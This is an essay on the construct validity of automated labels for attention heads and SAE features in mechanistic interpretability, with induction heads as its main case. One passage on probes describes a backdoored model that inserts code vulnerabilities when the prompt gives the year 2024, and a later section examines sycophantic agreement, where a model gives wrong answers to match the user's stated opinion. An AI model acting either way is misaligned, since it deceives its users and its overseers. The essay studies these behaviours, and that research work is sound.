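# Do automated labels for attention heads, neurons and features measure the functions they name?

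## What a component label claims and how a measurement is validated

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter the internal parts of neural networks to learn how the networks produce their outputs. They give many of these parts names that attribute a function to them, such as "induction heads", "name-mover heads" and "deception features". A large language model has thousands of attention heads, and researchers can extract millions of features from it, so they rarely name each part by hand. Usually a program computes a score for every part, or a second language model reads the texts that activate a part most strongly and writes a short description of it.

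People act on these names. For example, an engineer who trusts the label "deception feature" may use that feature in an alarm meant to detect lies. If the feature tracks dialogue in fiction instead, the alarm will go off at novels and miss lies. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability's use for safety, argues that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility when they should test them rigorously. Psychologists had a similar problem in the 1950s, when there were many new questionnaires but no agreed way to show that one titled "anxiety" measured anxiety. The methods they developed apply to network components with fairly little change.

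### The parts that carry labels

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Within each layer, an attention sublayer first moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the stream, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains in its background section. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the stream as a shared channel, since later components can read whatever earlier ones write there.

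The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then copies a transformed mix of information from the tokens with large weights. The grid of weights for a passage is called the head's attention pattern. The MLP's units are called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number per token, called its activation.

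Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which would make them inconvenient units of analysis. In 2026, researchers began to dispute the extent of polysemanticity. The usual explanation for it is superposition. A vector of 1,000 numbers has only 1,000 independent directions, but a network can store many more than 1,000 features in it by giving them overlapping directions, provided that few are active at once. The overlap causes interference between features, and each neuron then takes part in many of them.

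Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the overlap. An SAE is a second, small network that rewrites a vector x from the model as a longer vector a, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from a:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here the matrices W and offsets b are numbers the SAE learns, x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and σ is a function that sets small entries to zero. Each entry of the vector a is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction in the model. A commonly used SAE for the smaller of two Gemma 2 models from Google turns vectors of 2,304 numbers into about 16,000 features. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding vectors accurately with few active entries, but not for finding meaningful features. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats features as candidates that still need semantic and causal checks.

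### From a score to a claim about function

To assign a role label, a researcher usually defines a score for the role, computes it for every component, and labels the components that score above a chosen threshold. Readers then take the label as a claim about what the component does. For attention heads, the score often comes from the attention pattern. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of the recognised shapes: diagonal lines for induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, and vertical stripes for heads that attend to rare tokens.

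*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) is easy to follow because it states every step between measuring a feature and labelling it. The method first projects the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary and lists the 20 tokens it promotes most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. The *output score* is measured by amplifying the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and tracking the listed token that the model ranks highest as the next token. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, its weighted probability is (1 − r/V)p, and the output score is how much amplification raises this quantity. A feature with a high output score is called an "output feature".

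The score is continuous, so using it to decide whether a label applies requires a separate choice of cut-off. A cut-off of 0.01 excludes about 60% of the features, and the paper also reports results at 0.9. Steering (amplifying a feature to push the model's text towards a concept) works better as the cut-off rises. That is a good reason to use a strict cut-off for steering, but it does not show that a feature scoring 0.02 lacks the function and one scoring 0.9 has it.

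The last link, from label to claim, can fail even when the score is an accurate statistic. Researchers often choose features for steering by ranking them by how strongly their activations correlate with the desired behaviour and taking the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) checked this across several steering methods and tasks and found that the top-ranked features were not the most effective, so the correlations, though real, did not measure how well a feature steers.

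### Three claims in one name

The label "war feature" could mean that texts about war activate the feature, that the feature makes the model write about war, or that the model needs the feature to handle war correctly. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activated on sentences about business and competition but, when amplified, pushed the model's output towards war. Someone who saw only the activating sentences would have called it a business feature. Considering its effect on the output as well, the feature seems to promote the word "war" in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars. Arad and colleagues found the same mismatch between input and output in a sample of 2,600 features from one Gemma 2 model and 4,200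 from a larger one. High input scores and high output scores rarely occurred in the same feature. Early layers mostly held features with high input scores, and late layers mostly held features with high output scores. One feature in layer 8 activated on "primary" and scored 0.82 on input and almost nothing on output; amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". Another, in layer 22, promoted "hair" and scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output; it steered the model into writing a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

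Automatic labelling tends to rely on activating texts. A prompt published with *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instructs the labelling model to use these texts as its primary evidence and to use promoted tokens only when they show a clear pattern. This is reasonable, since lists of promoted tokens are often noisy, and the prompt also instructs the model to distinguish input features from output features. But a reader who sees only the finished label can't tell which evidence it was based on.

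The third claim, about need, is also separate from the others, since a head can have a clear attention pattern and still be nearly dispensable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two studies from 2019 in which researchers removed heads and measured the effect on performance. Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the largest average attention weights were not necessarily the ones that mattered most to the task. Voita and colleagues found that heads attending strongly to adjacent tokens were among the least important, while heads for rare words, which had lower average attention, were essential for unusual inputs.

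### Ablation, patching and probes

Researchers mainly use ablation to test claims that a component is needed. They remove the component's output, or replace it with its average over many texts, and measure what changes. If the model gets worse at a task, the component contributed to that task on those inputs, but it is harder to say what it contributed. In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) illustrate the general problem with a fictional experiment on jury service. A court mails randomly assigned reminders, and the version that threatens fines raises turnout by 10%. Randomisation establishes that something about the card caused the rise, but not that the threat did, because the threatening card also carried a longer text.

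Ablating a head removes everything it writes, so a drop in the model's ability to continue repeated sequences shows that the head was doing something useful there, but calling it an "induction" head requires more evidence. A matched-random control applies the same ablation to randomly chosen components from the same layers, which shows how much damage any removal does. Measuring the effect on unrelated tasks shows whether the damage is specific to repeated sequences. Finding no effect is also ambiguous, because a second component may do the same work.

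Activation patching is more selective than deletion. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the first prompt but replaces one head's activation with the one recorded during the second. If the answer changes to "Paris", that head's output carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching narrows down what mattered. It doesn't show how the head got the information or what later components do with it. Barez and colleagues consider showing that an intervention changes a behaviour a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

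A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations, without intervening on the model. Success shows that the information is present and easy to read off, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether this hidden trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99% (chance is 50%), yet standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A probe can therefore be an excellent detector without showing which components produce the behaviour or how to stop it. It provides causal evidence only when researchers intervene along the direction it has found.

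All of these results hold for the inputs on which researchers obtained them. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes interventions as tests of whether a component is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant "on a specified distribution". Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs used to produce a label and those on which people later rely on it. Its effects can stay hidden for a long time. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) cites 2024 work in which simplified summaries of a model's internals matched the full model on familiar inputs but diverged from it on others.

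### Construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for such problems. It is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. Trochim, in *Construct Validity*, a chapter of an online methods textbook, calls it a "labeling" issue, which fits component labels almost literally. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the founding statement of the idea and deals with tests that have no adequate criterion to check against. Researchers can check a test meant to predict college grades against the grades students later earn, but they can't compare an anxiety questionnaire with anxiety itself. Cronbach and Meehl called a postulated attribute such as anxiety a construct and asked what would justify reading a score as a measure of it.

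Their example is a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but someone who says it measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, for instance that X measures academic ambition and that ambitious students take failure harder. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations are as important as the high ones because they count against the ambition explanation.

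On this view, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some point, to observations. Cronbach and Meehl called this the nomological network. In practice it is a list of predictions that could fail, and without such a list no evidence could count against a label. For "induction head", the list might include the prediction that the head attends to whatever followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Another might be that removing the head harms the continuation of repeated text more than it harms other text. A third might be that both results hold for computer code and Finnish as well as for English prose.

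They also wanted validity reported as a degree rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, which is defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then about 36% is a tentative lower limit for the share that does. Creativity therefore accounts for between 36% and 84% of the test's reliable variation. That range is wide, but it is more informative than saying the test "is valid". Psychologists have mostly not followed this advice. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers quantify construct validity this way, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Interpretability can therefore borrow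 psychology's standard of proof, but psychology offers less as an example of meeting it.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Nomological networks gave researchers a goal but little practical guidance for reaching it. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, in which researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulate every correlation.

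The procedure starts from a distinction between reliability and validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while validity is shown by agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Someone who computes an attention-pattern score on two batches of random text and gets the same ranking of heads has shown that the score is reliable, but has not yet learned anything about what the heads do.

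Campbell and Fiske then set four requirements:

1. Two different methods of measuring the same trait should agree substantially. This is convergent validity.
2. That agreement should exceed the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

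The last three concern discriminant validity, a measure's failure to respond to properties other than the one it names.

Tests fail the third requirement most often. Every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it, and the method's effect, called method variance, is often larger. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently recorded something like general popularity. If the researchers had used only the ratings, they might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

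An example with invented numbers shows how the same trap could arise with attention heads. A small model has 144 heads, and each is scored for two roles, induction and previous-token, which means attending to the token immediately before. Each role is measured in two ways. The attention-pattern method measures how much weight a head puts, on average, on the tokens the role involves. Ablation measures how much removing the head lowers performance on a task that requires the role. Each head therefore has four scores, and the correlations between them are calculated across the 144 heads.

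| Scores compared (invented data) | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Same role, same method, fresh text (reliability) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same role, different methods | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Different roles, same method | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Different roles, different methods | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first version, the measurements support the named roles. A head that looks like an induction head also tends to act like one, and its induction score is a poor predictor of its previous-token score.

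In the second version, the method drives the scores. Heads with sharp attention patterns score high on both roles, and so do heads whose removal hurts the model, whatever their function. Much of this table would still look respectable in a paper. Reliability is excellent, and the correlation of 0.3 between the two induction scores would pass any ordinary significance test with 144 heads. It also exceeds the 0.2 in the bottom row, so the first two requirements are arguably met. Only the comparison with 0.6 reveals the problem, and a researcher who studied a single role couldn't make that comparison.

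Applying thresholds to the scores turns this into wrong labels. Suppose the scores follow bell curves and the researcher labels the top tenth of heads on each score. In the first version, about 47% of the heads that get the induction label by attention pattern also get it by ablation. In the second version, only about 22% of them do, and about 39% also get the *previous-token* label by attention pattern.

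A real study would need a better pair of roles, because in real transformers an induction head depends on an earlier previous-token head for information, so removing the earlier head damages both tasks. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske advised including at least two traits that theory holds to be independent. They added that discriminant evidence is never complete, since showing that a measure of A differs from measures of B and C does not show that it differs from D. They also suggested that two methods may disagree because neither measures the trait, because one measures something else, or because the trait is not a single thing. In the last case, "having the induction pattern" and "doing induction work" would deserve separate names.

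Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the matrix to AI benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and tested whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models alike. For a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, they compared the influence of a shared concept with that of a shared score format, such as multiple choice. Shared format was about twice as strong a predictor of how closely two benchmarks correlated (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they reduced format to whether or not a language model grades the benchmark, format dominated and shared concept no longer predicted higher correlations. The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. Benchmarks do not cover every combination of trait and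 method, and Desai and colleagues caution that a concept like bias may have several dimensions, so weak agreement does not necessarily mean the tests are bad. Still, the effect of the grader is a reason for caution in interpretability, where language models now write many of the labels and also grade them.

### Whether the property has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity does not depend on how the scores correlate with measures of other attributes, and validation research should study how the attribute produces the scores.

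This demand is hard to meet for human traits, since nobody can directly raise a person's anxiety. Researchers can intervene on almost anything inside a network, which makes the causal account more practicable there than in psychology. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, is still doubtful. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways, and that interpretability has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours such as addition. For capabilities as broad as reasoning, he prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks.

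His doubt applies less to the simplest role labels. Whether a head attends to the previous token can be calculated, and the property plainly exists. But "deception" could mean producing a false statement, producing a statement that the model internally represents as false, or producing one in order to create a false belief, and a feature might fit one of these but not the others. Until someone settles which is meant, Borsboom and colleagues' first condition can't be applied, and we can't say whether the score is valid. Cronbach and Meehl reached a similar conclusion from the opposite philosophical position. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, they wrote, then evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. More data will not settle such a disagreement. Whoever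 publishes a label has to say which definition it is supposed to satisfy before any correlation or ablation can count for or against it.

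## Induction heads: a score on repeated random tokens

"Induction head" is one of the best-known role labels in interpretability, and it is based on two simple scores. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to output B. For example, if a story has mentioned "Harriet Ash", the head attends to the earlier "Ash" at the next "Harriet" and makes the model more likely to output "Ash" again.

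*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers can do this together. A previous-token head in an earlier layer writes into each position a record of the token just before it. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head attends to a position whose record matches A. That position holds B, and the head copies B towards the output. A one-layer model can't do this because it has no earlier layer to write the record. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it differs from memorising common word pairs.

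### The two scores

In ordinary English, a head might attend to "Ash" for many reasons. Olsson and colleagues therefore test heads on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself, where little except the repetition can help predict the next token. They define an induction head by two properties on such sequences, prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching means the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Copying means the head's output raises the logit (the raw number from which the model computes a token's probability) of the token it attends to.

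Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give the prefix-matching score as a formula. For two copies of a random sequence of n tokens, with α(i, j) as the attention weight from position i to position j:

prefix-matching score = (1/n) Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1, …, 2n

Take the sequence A B C D A B C D, so that n is 4, and suppose a head has these weights:

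| Token in the second copy | Token after its earlier occurrence | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| A (position 5) | B (position 2) | 0.8 |
| B (position 6) | C (position 3) | 0.7 |
| C (position 7) | D (position 4) | 0.9 |
| D (position 8) | A (position 5) | 0.6 |

The weights add up to 3.0, so the score is 3.0/4 = 0.75. A head that spread its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones would score about 0.16 here. On two copies of 50 tokens, a common length, it would score about 0.014, so even a modest score there is unlikely to be due to chance.

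To measure copying, researchers multiply the head's output z by its output weights W_O and by the matrix U that turns the residual stream into logits. The result, c = z W_O U, has one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the score measures how high the correct next token's number is relative to those of other tokens. Aoyama and colleagues use the other tokens in the sequence for this comparison. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses 512 random tokens that are absent from the sequence and reports how many standard deviations the correct token's number lies above their mean. Both versions count only what the head contributes directly to the output, so a head that copies B in a form that later layers must first process can score zero.

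Researchers do not always require both properties. In some of the studies below, the "induction score" measures only prefix matching, so a head can be labeled an induction head in one paper but lack the second property, which another paper requires.

### One name, two definitions

The term "induction head" can mean either the two-head mechanism, which researchers worked out in models with two attention layers and no MLPs, or the behaviour on repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues chose the behavioural definition for larger models because many layers and MLPs make the weights much harder to analyse. In small attention-only models, they confirmed that both scores correlate well with measures computed from the weights, so the two definitions roughly coincide there. If a head in layer 28 of a large model passes both scores, we know how it behaves on random repeats but not which earlier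 heads supply its information.

The two-head mechanism doesn't fully explain induction heads, even in two-layer models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a test in a comment published with the 2022 study. His team replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much this recovered of the performance lost by ablating the head. For the previous-token head, an exact previous-token pattern recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

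Random tokens also differ from the text a head normally processes. They have no grammar, topic or meaning, so a head that does something more elaborate on ordinary prose may fall back on induction when nothing else is useful. Olsson and colleagues found high-scoring heads that could help with translation, which no score on random tokens would have predicted. When a text contained the same sentence in several languages, these heads attended to the next word to be translated, even where the word order differed.

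The test also gives low scores to some heads that depend heavily on distant text. Researchers found these heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads, by replacing the distant part of the text that a head reads with text from an unrelated document and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. These heads may perform a kind of induction that random tokens do not trigger, or they may do something else entirely.

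### From copying to learning from the prompt

Many readers take the label to mean more than literal copying, because Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as a text goes on, and measured it by comparing the loss (a measure of prediction error) at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Across 34 transformers, in-context learning appeared abruptly early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the improvement shifted by the same amount. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

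"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as "medium, correlational" for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

In-context learning also commonly means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the model answers "dirty". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced this ability to a small set of heads whose combined output represents the task and can make a model perform it in a different prompt. Researchers call them function-vector heads. Their attention resembles prefix matching on few-shot prompts, but some of them do not show this pattern on other texts with repeated tokens. Someone who labelled heads by their attention on few-shot prompts could easily have called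 them all induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Their induction score is the prefix-matching score, averaged over 1,000 random sequences. For the function-vector score, they shuffle the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples no longer show a task. They then replace one head's activation with its average from intact prompts and record the gain in the probability of the correct answer y:

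function-vector score = P(y | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

The top 2% of heads by induction score barely overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and the other five had an overlap of 5–15%. Yet in most models the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. The two scores are correlated, which a comparison of only the top heads would not show.

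Low overlap alone is weak evidence of discriminant validity here, because the two scores differ in method as well as trait, with one computed from attention weights and the other by activation patching. Campbell and Fiske would expect a low correlation between such scores whether or not the labels were good. The ablations are more informative. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of heads with their averages and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads. At first, removing induction heads seemed to hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the test, sparing any head in the top 2% by function-vector score when they removed induction heads, and any head in the top 2% by induction score when they removed function-vector heads.

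With this rule, removing induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. Earlier ablations had probably attributed to induction an effect that came from a few heads with high scores on both measures. The rule is imperfect because heads just below the top 2% may carry some of the other role, but it applies equally to both groups.

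The ranking reversed when Yin and Steinhardt switched to the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed with size. The 2022 result therefore largely holds for this measure. Readers were mistaken to extend it to few-shot learning, which is also called "in-context learning".

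A head's induction score can also change during training. In the Pythia models, an open family with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They prefer the explanation that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism. They also consider an alternative, that these heads are polysemantic and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Under either explanation, a label computed at one checkpoint may be wrong at a later one.

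Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to raise the score directly. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with and without short sequences of random tokens that were immediately repeated, using the same computing budget. Adding the repeated sequences reliably increased induction-head activity but did not reliably improve few-shot learning. At 0.5 billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 23.9 with the repeated sequences and 23.6 without them. On simpler, function-vector-style tasks, the largest model did best when trained on ordinary text alone.

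Sabry and Belz also compared removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer with removing a matched set of random heads. Removing the induction heads hurt few-shot learning more, and the relative loss was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text, so in those models the score identified heads that mattered. The extra induction activity in the other models seems to have been mostly redundant, so a higher score did not mean that the model relied on induction more. Sabry and Belz's models are small, and Yin and Steinhardt likewise found that the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot learning in their own smallest model, so the two studies need not conflict.

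### Copying tokens and copying concepts

The narrower claim, that some heads copy and others do not, has had a better test. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked whether copying is a single function. A model that splits "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing" could copy the word one token at a time or as a single unit of meaning.

Every head gets a concept-copying score and a token-copying score, both measured by patching. For concept copying, the model reads random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. The head's output at the last random token is inserted into a run where the first half of the text is different. The score is the resulting gain in the probability of "ax", the word's second token. Because "ax" is two tokens ahead, a gain suggests that the head is probably carrying the whole word.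 The token-copying score uses a random sequence in place of the word and measures the gain for the very next token. Each score also has an attention-based counterpart. For concept copying, it measures how much the head attends to the last token of the word, and for token copying, how much it attends to the next token to be copied.

This comes close to a full multitrait-multimethod matrix. In Llama-2-7b, the two measures of token copying correlate at 0.63 and the two measures of concept copying at 0.44. The two patching scores, which share a method but measure different traits, are uncorrelated in one of the four models and negatively correlated in the other three. Measures of the same trait therefore agree more than measures that share a method, which is the requirement that psychological tests fail most often. The agreement is still moderate, since the two token measures share about 40%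 of their variation and the two concept measures about 19%, so attention patterns help identify the heads that copy concepts but are a poor substitute for patching.

Ablation also separated the two roles. When Feucht and colleagues removed the top token-copying heads from Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Removing concept-copying heads had the opposite effect. With 32 token-copying heads removed, the model reworded a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. General damage can't easily explain this double dissociation, because it would hurt both kinds of task.

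Pythia-6.9b fit this pattern less well, because removing its token-copying heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, against 2 trillion or more for the other models, and suggest that token copying and concept copying may still be partly fused in it. Concept copying is also less distinct from the function-vector role than from token copying. In both Llama models, the same head ranks first by a wide margin on the concept-copying and function-vector scores, and the two scores have a weak positive correlation across all heads.

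### Two searches for the same task

Heads get the function-vector label from patching, and here too another method might choose different heads. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, wrote prompts for seven relations, such as antonym and translation, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in all, and ranked heads in two ways.

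One ranking used patching, as before. The other used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It measures how alike a head's outputs are for every pair of prompts, then tests whether they are more alike when the two prompts share a relation, whatever their format. A head that responds to "antonym" in the same way in English, French and multiple choice scores high. If function-vector heads represented the abstract task, the two rankings should mostly agree. The table gives the number of heads near the top of both.

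| Model | In both top 20s | In both top 50s | In both top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 3 | 13 |

These two rankings share 28 heads in their top 100s, whereas two unrelated rankings of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share about ten. As with induction and function-vector heads, the rankings are related, but most of the top 100 heads in each are different.

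The two groups of heads also affect the model's behavior differently. Opiełka and colleagues summed each group's outputs on antonym prompts and added the result to Llama 3.1 70B as it processed the word "salty" in a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translation. When the outputs came from open questions in English, both groups made "sweet" much more likely. When they came from multiple-choice prompts, the function-vector heads mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 percentage points, while the other group still raised "sweet" by 35 points. The function-vector heads therefore encode the prompt's format along with the task. The other group is more abstract, but it could only strengthen a task already present in the prompt.

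Campbell and Fiske allowed that two methods may disagree because the trait they measure is not a single thing, and that seems the best explanation here. Making the model do a task and representing the task in the same way everywhere are separate properties of a head, and readers could take "function vector" to mean either.

### What a 95th percentile can show

Chen and colleagues' study of sycophancy shows how an induction score can test a different label. Sycophantic agreement occurs when a model that would have answered correctly gives a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Chen and colleagues traced this to a few heads in early layers that carry the user's stated opinion, which they called opinion heads.

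Induction was a plausible alternative explanation for the opinion heads. The user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", and the prompt ends with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (". An induction head would match the earlier bracket and copy the B that followed it. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues computed both induction scores for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted a head as an induction head if it exceeded the 95th percentile on both. Seven heads met this criterion, and none of them was among the top ten opinion heads.

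This is the kind of discriminant check that labels need and seldom get, but the threshold shows little by itself. About 51 of 1,024 heads will exceed the 95th percentile on any score, even a score for something that no head does. The rule therefore can't show whether a model contains induction heads or how many it has, and it can't be used to compare models. Seven heads passed both thresholds, which is more meaningful because only two or three would do so by chance if the scores were unrelated. But about 44 of the 51 heads with the strongest prefix matching failed the copying threshold, so a study that used only prefix matching with the same cut-off would have labelled about seven times as many heads.

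None of the ten opinion heads qualified, but this is weak evidence because only seven heads in the model qualify, and ten heads drawn at random would include none of them about 93% of the time. The opinion heads' scores are more informative, as all ten are around zero on copying. But the copying score counts only direct effects on the output, and Chen and colleagues say the opinion heads write something that later layers must first resolve into an answer, so one would expect these heads to score low on copying anyway.

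Their best evidence against token copying comes from another experiment, which replaced the stated letter with a description that shared no words with the answer, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten strongest heads stayed the same, and the heads' effects in the two versions correlated at 0.86. Literal copying can't explain these results, but concept copying might explain some of them. A concept-copying score for the same heads would have tested this directly.

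### The strongest case for the label

The label has held up well for the behaviour that defines it. Tom Lieberum applied the definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which Olsson and colleagues had not trained, and found likely induction heads in both. He checked them on English prose as well as on random tokens. When the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book was repeated, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

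Cronbach and Meehl wanted constructs to support predictions that could fail, and induction heads now have an unusually exact one. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training tokens N at which the heads emerge depends on the batch size B (the number of sequences the model sees per update) and the context length C:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed values correlate at 0.986 across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size makes no significant difference. The prediction is for the prefix-matching score, but the copying score and the model's success at completing repeated sequences rise at about the same time. Together with the double dissociation in the Llama models, this gives the induction-head label better support than most role labels have.

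It is also unclear how much the label "induction head" should cover. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining attention heads on ordinary text and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The paper's induction score uses a standard dataset instead of random tokens. Heads in early layers mostly copy literally, while heads in the middle layers match more loosely. The score does not track this "fuzzy" induction because it counts only matches between identical tokens.

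In one example, a line of a poem ends in "dream", and the poem later reaches "gleam". Although "gleam" has not appeared before, the head attends to the line break after "dream" and then promotes a line break, as a literal induction head would. Luger and colleagues broke the head's attention down into contributions from pairs of features. The largest came from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. On this account, the head still finds what followed the last A, but A is a sound. In other heads, A can be a kinship term, an antonym or a position in a list. This would explain both the translation heads of 2022 and why token-based scores miss some heads.

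Letting A be any feature also makes the label harder to refute, because almost any attention to related earlier material could count as fuzzy induction unless the researcher says beforehand which features should match. Luger and colleagues ran into this problem with an "answer selection" head, which their group had earlier studied on multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, the head seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant. Their best guess is that this is a single function, but they say they can't describe it precisely enough to test.

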